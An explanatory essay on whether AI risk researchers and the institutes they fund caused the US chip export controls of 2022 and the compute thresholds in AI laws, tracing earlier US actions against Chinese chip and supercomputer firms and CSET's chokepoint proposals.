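# Did AI safety researchers cause the US chip controls and the compute thresholds in AI law?

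## The policies, the people and what "caused" means

In October 2022 the United States began requiring licences to sell advanced AI chips, and the machines that make them, to China. A year later President Biden issued an executive order requiring developers to report on the largest AI models they trained, and the European Union and several US states have since passed laws covering such models. People whose work on AI policy is motivated mainly by catastrophic risk (here "AI risk researchers", elsewhere often "the safety community") had proposed similar measures, and some of them later held government posts. Trade and security officials also had their own reasons to act. Whether the researchers caused any of this depends on which policy and which people are meant, and on what counts as causing it.

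### Compute, chips and licences

All these policies act on compute, the processing power used to train or run an AI system. Training a model means repeatedly adjusting a very large set of numbers using training data, and every adjustment takes arithmetic. The usual unit of compute is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. The size of a training run is measured in total FLOP, and the speed of a chip in FLOP per second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, compares the total to the distance a car has travelled; the chip's speed would then be the speedometer reading.

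The figure 10^26 FLOP, a one followed by 26 zeros, recurs in AI law. According to the article, it is roughly five times the compute used to train OpenAI's GPT-4. A single chip doing 300 trillion operations a second, the speed at which the 2022 US controls began to apply, would need more than ten thousand years to do 10^26 operations. Ten thousand such chips would need just over a year, even if none ever sat idle, so a developer would need more than forty thousand to finish within three months. The chips also have to pass results to one another constantly, so the speed of the links between them matters almost as much as the speed of the arithmetic.

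Developers pay for this because more training compute, together with more data and larger models, has fairly reliably produced more accurate models. The same article cites research finding that the compute used for notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and May 2024. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard argument that a government might regulate compute instead of data or algorithms because officials can detect it, count it and withhold it from people, and because very few companies supply it. A government can impose an export ban because it can withhold compute, and can set a legal threshold because compute can be counted.

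An export licence is a government's permission to send a controlled item to a particular buyer or country. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the rules for "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses. A licence requirement can be more or less strict depending on how BIS judges applications. Under a "presumption of denial" it refuses nearly all of them, which is why *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, described the 2022 chip rule as a licence requirement that was in practice a ban. BIS can also loosen a control without lifting it, as it did in January 2026 when it moved Nvidia's H200 and similar chips from presumption of denial to case-by-case review, on condition that a laboratory in the United States tests them first, according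 to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026).

BIS has two further instruments. Its Entity List names foreign organisations to which controlled exports need a licence. The foreign direct product rule extends US controls to goods that other countries make with US technology. This rule is powerful because the chip industry is full of chokepoints, steps in the supply chain where there are so few suppliers that they can cut others off. A factory in Taiwan that makes an AI chip to a Chinese company's design uses American machines, so BIS can claim a say over the sale. McGuire (2025) argued in testimony to a House of Representatives committee that nobody can manufacture advanced chips without equipment from the United States and its allies.

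A limit on chip sales and a legal threshold on training runs are easy to confuse because both are expressed as large numbers of operations. The 2022 chip controls required a licence for chips that could both perform 300 trillion operations a second and exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second. The rule applied whatever the buyer planned to do with the chip, so even a Chinese hospital that wanted one to read X-rays needed a licence. A training-compute threshold applies to a model, wherever its chips came from. Under Biden's order, a Californian company using legal chips had to report once a model passed 10^26 FLOP, but it was still allowed to train the model.

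The two policies also have different purposes. Export controls deny chips to a rival, whereas the thresholds mostly help a government decide which models to examine more closely. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* recommends them only as that kind of filter, partly because better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for a given result. Research it cites estimates that this gain is equivalent to doubling the training budget every nine months, so a fixed threshold catches fewer and fewer of the models it was meant to catch.

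Cloud computing falls between the two. A customer can rent the chips in someone else's data centre without importing them, and WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a law firm's briefing, quotes earlier BIS advice that such a service fell outside the export rules. One response is a know-your-customer rule, which makes cloud providers identify their customers and report some of them. Another, which BIS adopted only in November 2026, is to require a licence for the chips whenever a data centre will provide a lot of computing power to Chinese companies.

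### The measures at issue

The dates for the chip controls up to 2025 come from the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), and the dates for the November 2026 rule come from Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* covers the order, the EU act, the two proposals by BIS and California's first bill. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) covers the later state laws.

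| Date | Measure | What it does | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oct 2022 | Chip and equipment controls | Licence for advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment going to China | In force, with many amendments |
| Oct 2023 | First extension | Catches chips designed for China just below the 2022 lines | Part of the current controls |
| Oct 2023 | Executive Order 14110 | Reports on models above 10^26 FLOP, or 10^23 if trained mainly on biological sequences | President Trump revoked it on taking office in 2025 |
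| Jan 2024 | Cloud customer proposal | US cloud providers identify foreign customers and report certain large training runs | Proposal under the revoked order |
| Feb 2024 | California SB 1047 | Duties for developers of models above 10^26 FLOP | The legislature passed it; the governor vetoed it |
| June 2024 | EU AI Act | Presumes "systemic risk" above 10^25 FLOP; developers must test models and report incidents | Adopted |
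| Sept 2024 | Reporting proposal | Developers and cloud providers report on models above set thresholds | Proposal under the revoked order |
| Dec 2024 | Second extension | Adds high-bandwidth memory, more equipment and 140 Entity List names | Part of the current controls |
| Jan 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule | Worldwide chip licensing in three tiers of countries | BIS declined to enforce it from May 2025 and rescinded most of it in Nov 2026 |
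| Jan 2026 | California SB 53 | Published safety frameworks; incident reports within 15 days | In force |
| Nov 2026 | Remote access rule | Licence for chips in data centres that provide significant compute to Chinese companies | In force |
| Jan 2027 | New York RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315 | Similar duties; 72-hour incident reports in New York, outside audits in Illinois | Enacted |

The entries in the table have very different origins, so one answer about cause is unlikely to fit them all. A bureau drafted some of them, a president signed one, and legislatures voted on others after hearings and lobbying. Some were also based on others. Dougherty (2026) reported in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* that Illinois modelled its law on the Californian and New York bills. If researchers shaped the Californian text, they also have some indirect share in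 the Illinois one.

### Three groups of people

"The researchers" is a slippery phrase in this debate, because it can cover three sets of people whose influence would leave different traces.

The narrowest set consists of researchers at organisations that exist to work on AI risk. They publish proposals, and the natural evidence for their influence is a proposal that predates a rule and resembles it in some particular that other people were unlikely to have thought of. Dates already exclude some candidates. The paper by Sastry and colleagues appeared in February 2024, so it cannot have caused the controls of 2022 or the order of 2023, and its abstract in fact describes governments as already steering the flow of compute to competing countries. (Earlier work by the same people could still have done so.)

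Some policy institutes take money from the funders of AI risk work. The most important here is the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, which opened in 2019 with money from Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI risk work that renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. An analyst at such an institute may study Chinese chip factories purely as a question of military balance and have no opinion about AI catastrophe, so her employer's grant does not make her an AI risk researcher.

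The third group is officials who once worked at those institutes. Of the three groups, only they can put words into a rule, but they have to work within a statute and satisfy their superiors, lawyers and other departments.

The claim that a funder influenced a rule through an institute and then an official needs separate evidence at every step, and at each step the cause might run backwards. A funder may pick an institute because its founders already planned the work. A government that has decided to restrict chips will want to hire people who understand chips, and their careers will look the same as if they had talked the government into it. The agency that issues a rule may also not be the one that wrote it. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement of the November 2026 rule, described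 the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale took that wording as a sign that agencies were split over whether to issue the rule at all.

### Four questions about cause

The counterfactual effect of something is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. Nobody can observe what would have happened, so every estimate is an inference, and it depends on what one imagines removing. If a single report had never been written, another analyst would probably have written much the same report a few months later. Far more might have changed without fifteen years of AI risk research, its funding and everyone it trained. Two people can therefore agree on every fact and still disagree about "the effect of the researchers" because they are imagining the absence of different things.

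It also helps to split the question of cause into four smaller ones: whether the measure would have existed without the researchers, when it would have come, how broad it would have been, and what technical form it would have taken. The last three arise only if the measure would have existed anyway, but in that case they can matter a good deal.

There are strong explanations other than the researchers' influence for why the chip controls exist at all. The US government had been tightening technology controls on Chinese firms for years before 2022, and BIS justified the 2022 rule by citing China's weapons programmes, military modernisation and surveillance.

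Influencing when a policy takes effect is less visible than causing the policy, but it can still matter. According to the Congressional Research Service's 2025 report, US exports of chipmaking equipment to China rose from $1.4 billion in 2014 to $6.8 billion in 2021. Some of those machines made ordinary chips that the controls never covered, so the 2021 figure overstates how much equipment a year's difference in timing would have affected, but the amount would still have been sizeable. The November 2026 rule on remote access may be an example of an effect mainly on timing. The House of Representatives had already passed a bill against remote access in January. When the rule came out, Rush Doshi, a former White House official, attributed it to a controversy around Nvidia's former chief executive, as VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* reported. If Doshi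 is right, the controversy explains why the rule came in November, but does much less to explain why Washington wanted one.

The Entity List restricts buyers by name, and firms can restructure to get around it. The 2022 controls instead covered every buyer in China, even an American company running a data centre there. CSIS explained this breadth by Beijing's policy of "military-civil fusion", which gives the armed forces access to the best commercial technology and so leaves Washington no reliable way to sell to Chinese companies without also supplying the military. That fully explains the breadth of the rule without reference to AI risk, though there may have been other reasons for it.

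The technical details of the thresholds had large consequences. Because a chip needed a licence only if it met both parts of the threshold, Nvidia could keep its chips' processing speed and slow the links between them. It cut the link speed from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second and sold the resulting chips in China as the A800 and H800, until BIS closed the gap in October 2023. The Chinese company DeepSeek used the H800 for its language model. Someone who only helped choose the link-speed threshold, and had no say in whether there would be controls, would still have affected what Chinese developers could buy for a year. The choice of training thresholds also mattered. The EU act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP covered models already on the market when it passed, including GPT-4, while the American threshold of 10^26 was aimed at future models.

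### When several causes would each have been enough

Suppose two neighbours see smoke from the same house and each calls the fire brigade. Either call alone would have brought an engine, so judged only by counterfactual effect, neither made a difference to whether one arrived, even though it arrived because people called. Philosophers call an outcome overdetermined when it has several causes, each sufficient on its own.

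Asking the four questions reveals some effects that the simple test misses. If one neighbour rang ten minutes before the other, her call changed when the fire engine came. If she mentioned chemicals in the garage, that may have changed which engines came and how many.

The chip controls could well be a case of this kind. If worry about China's military and worry about advanced AI were each enough to produce the controls, the government would have adopted them even if one of those worries had been absent. Evidence that security officials had sufficient reasons therefore doesn't rule out a contribution from the researchers. Nor does the government's adoption of a measure after researchers proposed it show that the proposal was necessary.

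Another possibility is that officials wanted to act against China's AI industry but did not know which chips to restrict or how to define them, while analysts outside government knew this but had no power to act. In that case the controls needed both groups, and each can truthfully say they would not have happened without it. Most of the dispute over 2022 is about which of these two accounts is closer to the truth. The text of the rule cannot settle that, because it would be the same either way.

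Whether the measures were wise is a separate question from who brought them about. McGuire calls the equipment controls the most decisive source of leverage the United States has in its technology competition with China. But CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* finds limited progress towards their goals and a clear acceleration of Beijing's drive to make its own chips.

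In practice people do mix the two up, and this affects their testimony. A funder that regards the controls as a success has a motive to claim some of the credit. An opponent who wants the controls to look like the project of a small ideological circle has a motive to give that circle all the blame, which would exaggerate its influence in the same way. Officials, meanwhile, are usually reluctant to say that an idea came from somebody else.

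## US action against Chinese chip and computer firms before 2021

Before CSET opened in 2019, the US government had already blocked sales of American processors to China's supercomputer builders, cut a Chinese telecoms company off from American parts and passed a permanent export control law. CSET cannot have caused any of these actions. If this campaign would have led to the 2022 controls without AI safety researchers, they had little effect on whether the controls exist, though they may have affected the timing or details. This section traces the campaign step by step to see where it was heading.

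### Supercomputers and nuclear weapons

The United States limited the computing power its rivals could buy long before AI policy existed. *Hard Then, Harder Now*, a study of Cold War export controls, describes CoCom, a committee through which the United States and its allies kept computers and many other goods from the Soviet bloc, and a related body for China. Washington also at one time restricted fast processors by their speed, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second. Michael Hayden, a former head of the National Security Agency, wrote in 2015 that he had argued against those limits when he took over the agency, because they were hurting the American computer industry on which it relied. The government kept the limits for places such as Cuba and North Korea but relaxed them greatly elsewhere, according to The Register's *US govt bans Intel from selling chips to China's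 supercomputer boffins* (2015). The 2022 chip controls were therefore not the first to use a performance threshold.

The Entity List instead restricts exports to named organisations. The complex that develops and tests China's nuclear weapons has been on it since June 1997, as the Bureau of Industry and Security (2020) noted when it added ten affiliates. The first big step against Chinese computing came from the same worry about nuclear weapons. In August 2014 the Commerce Department told Intel that it needed a licence to ship its Xeon and Xeon Phi processors for certain supercomputer projects in China. Intel applied for one, and the department refused.

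In February 2015 BIS put four Chinese institutions on the Entity List: the National University of Defense Technology and the supercomputing centres in Changsha, Guangzhou and Tianjin. BIS said in *Addition of Certain Persons to the Entity List* (2015) that it acted because the university had used American processors to build two supercomputers, Tianhe-1A and Tianhe-2, which the government believed were used in "nuclear explosive activities". Tianhe-2 was then the fastest publicly known computer in the world. The listing stopped Intel and Nvidia from selling to the four institutions, according to eWeek's *U.S. Blocks Intel From Supplying Chips for Chinese Supercomputers*. Seven years later, the US blocked sales of Nvidia's best processors to the whole of China.

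The 2015 listing was fairly mild. BIS said it would judge license applications for the Chinese institutions case by case, but the same notice set a presumption of denial for seven people and companies that BIS accused of supporting the Haqqani Network, a militant group. The Export Administration Act, the statute behind BIS's regulations, had expired in August 2001, and presidents had since kept the regulations in force under emergency powers that they had to renew.

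The Entity List's voting rules favour its growth whoever is in office. A committee of the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, with the Treasury where appropriate, adds names by majority vote but needs a unanimous vote to remove or change one. A single department can therefore keep a company on the list even if all the others want it removed.

### Trade grievances and a permanent law

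In January 2017, the last month of the Obama administration, the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology published *Ensuring Long-Term U.S. Leadership in Semiconductors*, a report on the chip industry that was mainly a complaint about trade. The council described a Chinese plan to put about $150 billion of public and state-influenced money into chips over ten years, along with pressure on foreign companies to hand over technology and theft of technology they withheld. It also worried that the US military might lose access to leading-edge chips that its potential adversaries lacked.

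The advisers rejected slowing China down as a central aim, saying that "even if that were possible, it would not be desirable". They wanted the United States to innovate faster instead. They thought export controls should serve only national security, since using them for economic ends could easily backfire. They also thought that acting without allies was becoming less effective because the industry was so international. A former chief executive of Intel co-chaired the working group, and its members included the executive chairman of Qualcomm and a former head of Applied Materials, which makes chipmaking equipment. Companies like these earn money by selling abroad, so the advisers' caution is unsurprising.

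Two of the recommendations nevertheless pointed towards tighter controls. The council wanted the government to help allies strengthen their own controls. It also suggested that officials should judge the danger of particular exports partly by how China behaved, so that subsidies meant to ruin a defence supplier could count as a reason to refuse a sale. Officials could then use security controls to respond to a trade grievance. In *Supporting a Vibrant and Competitive American Semiconductor Industry* (2017), the U.S. Department of Commerce welcomed the report as partly an answer to Chinese protectionism. Still, official advice at the time suggested that the government would fund research and work more closely with allies, and that a unilateral ban was quite unlikely.

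The Trump administration was more willing to act alone. It barred ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment, from buying American products because the company had broken US sanctions on Iran and North Korea. The ban was a punishment for that offence and had little to do with chips.

The Export Control Reform Act, which President Trump signed on 13 August 2018 as part of the annual defence bill, mattered more in the long run. It replaced the emergency powers that the controls had relied on with a statute that has no expiry date. It also exempted BIS from the usual duties to publish a draft rule, invite public comment and wait before the rule takes effect. BIS had already avoided those steps in 2015 by treating its listings as foreign affairs, but the Act wrote the exemption into law. The exemption makes it harder to tell who influenced a rule, because BIS can issue one without leaving a public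 record of who asked for which change.

### Why the first Huawei controls failed

In 2019 the administration added Huawei, China's largest telecoms company, to the Entity List. According to *Hard Then, Harder Now*, the aim was to keep Huawei's equipment out of the world's 5G mobile networks.

The results disappointed officials. Gregory Allen of CSIS called the episode "a humbling experience" for the administration in an interview with The Wire China, a magazine that spoke to more than two dozen current and former officials about the controls. He said suppliers argued that their goods were not American exports because they had not been shipped from the United States.

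That argument worked because Huawei designed many of its own chips through a subsidiary, HiSilicon, and paid factories abroad to make them. When TSMC, the Taiwanese company that dominates advanced manufacturing, made a chip in Taiwan and shipped it to China, nothing crossed an American border. The existing foreign direct product rule covered very little of this trade. Among other conditions, both the item and the American technology used to make it had to be under national security controls, as The National Law Review's *New BIS Changes to EAR Direct Product Rule to Tighten Supply Chain* explains. An ordinary commercial chip could easily fall outside those controls.

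In May 2020 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rewrote the rule so that a foreign factory needed a licence to make chips to Huawei's designs if it used certain American equipment, software or technology. BIS acted under what it called existing authority in the 2018 Act, according to the abstract of its *Export Administration Regulations* (2020), so it needed no new vote in Congress. The change gave the US government a say over Huawei's orders at TSMC.

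The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) still applied the new rule only to named companies, Huawei and its affiliates, through a footnote on their Entity List entries, as Akin Gump's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls over Foreign-Made Items in Huawei's Contract Manufacturing* (2020) describes. On the same day, it extended until August a temporary licence that allowed some business with Huawei. The law firm Skadden (2020) observed that the rule seemed to spare American chipmakers, who also use factories abroad, and that it was far less severe than Senator Ben Sasse might have wanted. BIS later tightened the rule again in *Addition of Huawei Non-U.S. Affiliates to the Entity List*, which listed more affiliates, replaced the temporary licence with a narrower one and revised the product rule itself.

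These actions have a straightforward explanation that doesn't involve AI, which is that officials wanted to hurt one company, found that their tool did not work and built a better one. But other people noticed what the new tool could do. Chris McGuire, who was then leading research at the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Congress had created, told The Wire China that the Trump administration had shown the United States had the regulatory means to cut China off.

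In June 2019 BIS listed the supercomputer maker Sugon, three chip companies in which it held a direct or indirect stake, and the Wuxi Jiangnan Institute of Computing Technology, which belongs to the Chinese military. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List and Revision of an Entry* (2019), Sugon, the Wuxi institute and the defence university that BIS had listed in 2015 were leading China's effort to build an exascale computer, which does a billion billion operations a second, and Sugon had publicly acknowledged military customers. This time BIS set a presumption of denial for licence applications. It also amended the university's 2015 entry, because the university had been buying goods under another name at four addresses that were not on the list.

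### SMIC, Phytium and the demand for a wider rule

The administration also tried to limit China's ability to manufacture chips. According to The Wire China, it pressed the Netherlands to restrict sales to China of the most advanced machines made by ASML, the Dutch company that leads the world in lithography, the printing of circuit patterns onto silicon. It used diplomacy because the machines were Dutch exports and it was up to the Dutch government to block their sale. Unlike nearly all the other actions in the record, this one targeted a type of machine and a whole country rather than particular companies.

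In December 2020 the Commerce Department added SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, to the Entity List. Within days Michael McCaul, the senior Republican on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and Senator Marco Rubio complained that the listing was too weak. They asked the department to apply the foreign direct product rule to SMIC, as it had to Huawei, and asked the new administration again in March 2021, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *McCaul, Rubio Call for Strengthening of Entity List Rules for SMIC*. In the March letter, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee (2021) also published, they gave SMIC's ties to the Chinese military as the reason.

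Some officials and legislators were already losing faith in judging buyers one at a time. By November 2020 BIS had tightened its rules on sales to military users and changed an exemption for civilian ones. Those rules depended on what a buyer was and did, so they could cover companies that were not on any list. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Letter to Secretary Ross re Oversight of Export Control Licensing* (2020), members of Congress praised the changes but doubted whether any company operating in China could safeguard licensed technology or trust a customer's promise about how it would use that technology. If they were right, even a licence limited to a civilian Chinese buyer offers little protection.

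In April 2021, *China Builds Advanced Weapons Systems Using American Chip Technology* (Nakashima and Shih 2021) described a supercomputer at a secretive military site in southwest China. The computer was simulating the heat and drag on hypersonic vehicles, missiles that fly through the atmosphere at more than five times the speed of sound. Its chips came from Phytium, which presented itself as a commercial company. Analysts told The Washington Post that Phytium had designed the chips with American software and that a Taiwanese factory full of American machinery had made them. The site had been on the Entity List for more than two decades, but this had not stopped it from getting chips designed with American software.

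The Post published its account on 7 April, and the next day BIS added Phytium and six other supercomputing bodies to the Entity List, with a presumption of denial for export licences. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2021) cited support for China's military, its "destabilizing" modernisation and its weapons of mass destruction programmes. Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, named nuclear and hypersonic weapons in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Adds Seven Chinese Supercomputing Entities to Entity List* (2021). McCaul later objected that the department had acted only after the article. But the notice's docket number begins 210406. If those digits are a date, as they appear to be in other BIS notices, the bureau had a file open the day before the article came out. The reporting may still have sped up the listing, since journalists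 normally ask a department for comment before they publish.

The listing had the same weakness as the first Huawei controls because BIS did not apply the foreign direct product rule. Martin (2021) reported for Bloomberg that Phytium could legally go on buying from TSMC. TSMC stopped supplying it anyway, according to The Asia Business Daily's *First Enforcement of US Supercomputer Sanctions... TSMC Halts Supply to Phytium*.

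Within a week, McCaul and Senator Tom Cotton wrote to Raimondo to ask for much broader controls, in a letter that Transport Topics (2021) dates to 13 April. They wanted a licence requirement on chip design software for every user in China. They also wanted the foreign direct product rule to cover any Chinese company that designed chips at 14 nanometres or below, the label for a fairly advanced generation of manufacturing. In the letter, published in full in House Foreign Affairs Committee's *McCaul, Cotton Ask Administration to Restrict Sale of Chip-Making Software to China*, they argued that the Huawei and Phytium cases had exposed the drawbacks of controlling exports by end user. They wrote that exporting advanced technology to any Chinese company was effectively delivering it to the army. They made their whole case on military grounds and never mentioned AI.

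### Was a countrywide ban coming anyway?

| Step | Legal tool | What decided whether a sale needed permission |
|---|---|---|
| Supercomputing centres, 2015 | Entity List | Buyer's name |
| ZTE, 2018 | Ban on buying American products | Buyer's name |
| Huawei and Sugon, 2019 | Entity List | Buyer's name |
| Huawei's chips, 2020 | Foreign direct product rule | Buyer's name and the American technology used |
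| Military-use rules, by Nov 2020 | General export rules | Buyer's military links or purpose |
| ASML's machines | Pressure on the Dutch government | Type of machine and country |
| SMIC, Dec 2020 | Entity List | Buyer's name |
| Phytium and six others, Apr 2021 | Entity List | Buyer's name |
| Chip controls, Oct 2022 | General export rules and foreign direct product rule | Performance of the chip and country |

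CSET could not have caused the actions in the first two rows, the advisers' report or the 2018 Act, because it did not yet exist. It was less than six months old when BIS listed Sugon, so it is very unlikely to have influenced that decision. From 2020 the dates no longer help, because CSET and NSCAI were both studying chips while the administration was dealing with Huawei and SMIC. CSET's founding date also doesn't rule out influence by other people who worried about AI before 2019. The better evidence for those years is that officials had sufficient other reasons to act, such as nuclear simulation, broken sanctions and control of telecoms networks.

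In April 2021, this record alone would have supported a good argument that a countrywide ban was coming. Listed companies could take new names or order through suppliers abroad, and civilian companies left off the lists could have military customers. Officials had responded to several of these gaps with stronger measures. If every Chinese company might pass its chips to the army, there is little point in listing companies separately, and two senior Republicans had already reached that conclusion in writing. Since 2018, a president had also been able to impose such a ban without further permission from Congress. *How Domestic Institutions Shape the Global Tech War*, by Bradford, Li and Waxman, argues that American institutions favour export controls run by the executive over large-scale industrial policy.

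Export controls grew in a similar way during the Cold War, without any push from AI researchers. *Hard Then, Harder Now* finds that CoCom's controls kept spreading even though its members meant them to be selective. In the 1970s US officials shifted their focus from finished products to the know-how for designing and making them, which widened the controls because it made military and civilian uses harder to separate. The pressure continued after April 2021. Reports later that year of a possible new hypersonic test revived the argument in Washington about Chinese companies' use of TSMC, according to The China Project's *Alibaba's silicon chip in the age of hypersonic missiles*.

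The case against begins with the fact that officials long had the means to impose such a ban and did not. The Trump administration was hostile to Chinese technology companies and had a permanent statute from August 2018 and a working foreign direct product rule from May 2020, yet by the time it left office it had mostly restricted individually named companies. The Biden administration began by listing seven more, and did not apply the foreign direct product rule to them. Controls can also be loosened. Washington once restricted exports of processors above certain speeds, then relaxed those limits for most countries when they began to hurt American companies. The advisers' report and the temporary licence for Huawei reflected the same commercial interest. A ban covering a whole country costs sellers far more than a listing does, and The Wire China puts China's share of Nvidia's revenue in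 2022 at 21 percent.

Nearly all of the hawks' demands concerned China's ability to design and manufacture its own chips. Even if the Commerce Department had granted everything in the McCaul–Cotton letter, Nvidia could still have sold its best processor, the A100, to any Chinese internet company that was not blacklisted. The 2022 controls stopped those sales, and the earlier record contains no proposal to stop them.

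The trend is decent evidence that Washington would eventually have put broader controls on Chinese chipmaking, but much weaker evidence that it would have banned sales of finished AI chips. Concern about supercomputers could have led to such a ban without any interest in AI, because supercomputers also use large numbers of fast processors with fast links between them. But officials worried about supercomputers could have restricted those processors throughout China since at least 2015, and for six years they kept listing individual laboratories and companies instead.

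## What researchers proposed, and how closely the 2022 controls matched it

CSET's analysts advised against a countrywide ban on finished AI chips. Saif Khan and Carrick Flynn wanted the United States and its allies to withhold from China the machines that make advanced chips but keep selling it the chips, except to its military, its surveillance services and a few other kinds of buyer. The 2022 controls are close to this plan on machines but contradict it on chips.

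### Hardware as something to control

The idea that governments might control AI through its hardware was in print by early 2018. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) compared computing hardware with fissile material and chemical plants, which inspectors monitor to check that states comply with arms agreements. It suggested a public or semi-public database of where the world's computing resources are. It said such monitoring would be even more valuable if governments later wanted "enforceable limitations on how hardware could be used". The suggestion was tentative, and the first question it left open was how feasible monitoring computing resources worldwide would be. The passage does not mention China or export licences.

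A month later, Tim Hwang, a research affiliate at the MIT Media Lab, made a broader case in *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2018). He thought writers on AI's social effects had treated computing power as something that kept growing, and had paid little attention to who makes it and where. In 2016 TSMC had 59 percent of the market for making chips to other companies' designs, and it made much of Nvidia's high-performance range. Hwang called hardware a "tangible point of control" and made much the same case for governing it that Sastry and colleagues made in 2024.

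Hwang expected export controls to matter partly because they already existed. He described American rules that sorted countries into tiers and required a review before the sale of computers above certain performance thresholds, and he cited the 2015 refusal to supply the builders of Tianhe-2. So he took the idea from existing government policy. He also warned that the controls might not work forever, because new methods might need less computing power, and worries about access to hardware would give people more reason to look for such methods.

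### The chokepoint argument

CSET's analysts turned this general idea into a plan aimed at China. CSET's *Why AI Chips Matter* lists two early papers on how to use the chip supply chain, one by Khan from December 2019 and one by Flynn from February 2020. Khan and Flynn's *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips* set out the core argument in April 2020. Khan's *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* worked through the options in detail in January 2021.

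The argument starts from the cost of using old chips. The industry labels each new generation of manufacturing with a smaller number of nanometres, and each fits roughly twice as many transistors into the same space as the one before. Khan estimated that a country limited to chips older than the 16-nanometre generation would pay five times as much for computing as one with 5-nanometre chips, then the best available. With only chips older than the 28-nanometre generation, it would pay 13 times as much. CSET's *AI Chips*, which Khan wrote with Alexander Mann in 2020, estimated that running AI on older AI chips or general-purpose processors would cost tens to thousands of times as much. China could still build AI systems without the newest chips, but it would pay far more for each one.

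Very few companies can make the newest chips. Khan and Flynn counted 94 chipmakers that had reached or planned to reach the 180-nanometre generation of 1999, but only three for the 5-nanometre generation of 2020: TSMC, Samsung and Intel. A leading factory cost more than $10 billion. SMIC, China's most advanced chipmaker, had recently begun making small numbers of 14-nanometre chips, which put it about half a decade behind.

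Chipmakers in turn depend on the companies that supply their machines. Khan and Flynn estimated that chipmaking equipment accounts for up to 80 percent of the cost of building a factory, though they also noted an industry figure of 57 percent. The United States, the Netherlands and Japan together held more than 90 percent of the equipment market, and China about 2 percent. Khan gives these figures for the main suppliers:

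| Supplier | Country | Share of world equipment market | Share of its revenue from China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied Materials | United States | 18% | 29% |
| ASML | Netherlands | 17% | 15% |
| Lam Research | United States | 12% | 16% |
| Tokyo Electron | Japan | 12% | 18% |
| KLA | United States | 6% | 16% |
| Nikon | Japan | 2% | 28% |

These shares understate the concentration, because a factory needs dozens of types of machine and some types have only one or two makers. Lithography is the most important example. Only ASML and Nikon sold lithography machines that could mass-produce chips at 90 nanometres or below. ASML alone made the extreme ultraviolet machines needed to mass-produce 5-nanometre chips. Both companies made an older type, the argon fluoride immersion machine, which was essential for most of the generations in between.

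Lithography machines also suit particular generations of chip, so governments can choose roughly how advanced a factory's chips can become. Khan reasoned that a Chinese factory without the right lithography machine would have no reason to buy the other equipment for the same production line. The United States had its own chokepoint in chip design software, where its companies held 96 percent of the market.

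The two analysts said China could not quickly replace these machines because building them takes so much experience. ASML sold its first extreme ultraviolet machine in 2010 and needed another decade to make the technology good enough for mass production. CSET estimated that China would need at least ten years to develop a commercial version and might never manage it. A Shanghai company, SMEE, was planning an immersion machine for 28-nanometre chips, but Khan expected it to process wafers, the silicon discs on which factories make chips, at less than a third of the rate of the leading models. No factory was yet mass-producing chips with SMEE's machines.

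China's national chip fund had also put far more into factories ($8.3 billion by 2017) than into equipment and materials (at most $1 billion). China had recruited perhaps a thousand engineers from Taiwan's chip industry, but Taiwan had no significant equipment industry to recruit from. Khan and Flynn doubted that many American, Japanese or Dutch specialists would go to China instead, because controls on the machines would also make it illegal for them to provide their expertise there.

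They then estimated that if the three countries refused to sell, Chinese companies' share of the world's chipmaking capacity would fall from 15.2 to 10.6 percent. Measured by the number of transistors produced, which gives more weight to advanced factories, it would fall from 3 percent to 0.2 percent. They assumed that China would eventually lose every factory able to work at 45 nanometres or below, as its existing machines wore out and it failed to repair them. The collapse of the chipmaker Fujian Jinhua made that more plausible. After the United States put strict controls on the company in 2018, American and Dutch suppliers withdrew their support staff, and its new $6 billion factory stopped work. But Fujian Jinhua was still installing its machines, so its case is weaker evidence of what would happen to an established factory with experienced engineers and a stock of spare parts.

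The plan was supposed to cost equipment makers little. World demand for chips would stay the same, so companies outside China would build the factories that China could not, and buy the machines for them. Khan allowed for about two years of lower revenue. Over that time, controls on machines for 16-nanometre chips and below would cost equipment makers about $920 million in gross margin, while controls covering every factory in China would cost them about $11.2 billion. He wanted governments to pay the companies similar amounts for research, partly to persuade allies to join.

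The supplier figures are the strongest part of the argument. The estimate of China's progress is much less certain, and Khan acknowledged that a surprise was possible.

### Machines first, chips afterwards

Khan proposed that governments first stop the growth of China's advanced chip factories by withholding machines and materials. If that proved politically impossible or failed, they could restrict design software and the licensed designs that Chinese companies build into their own chips. Governments should restrict the chips themselves only once China had to import them.

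The order matters because a ban on chips encourages the buyer to make its own. Khan pointed out that after the US stopped Intel from supplying China's supercomputing centres in 2015, they bought Chinese-designed processors, which Chinese factories may also have made. Khan and Flynn therefore warned that restricting chips might be unwise until the controls on machines had limited China's manufacturing.

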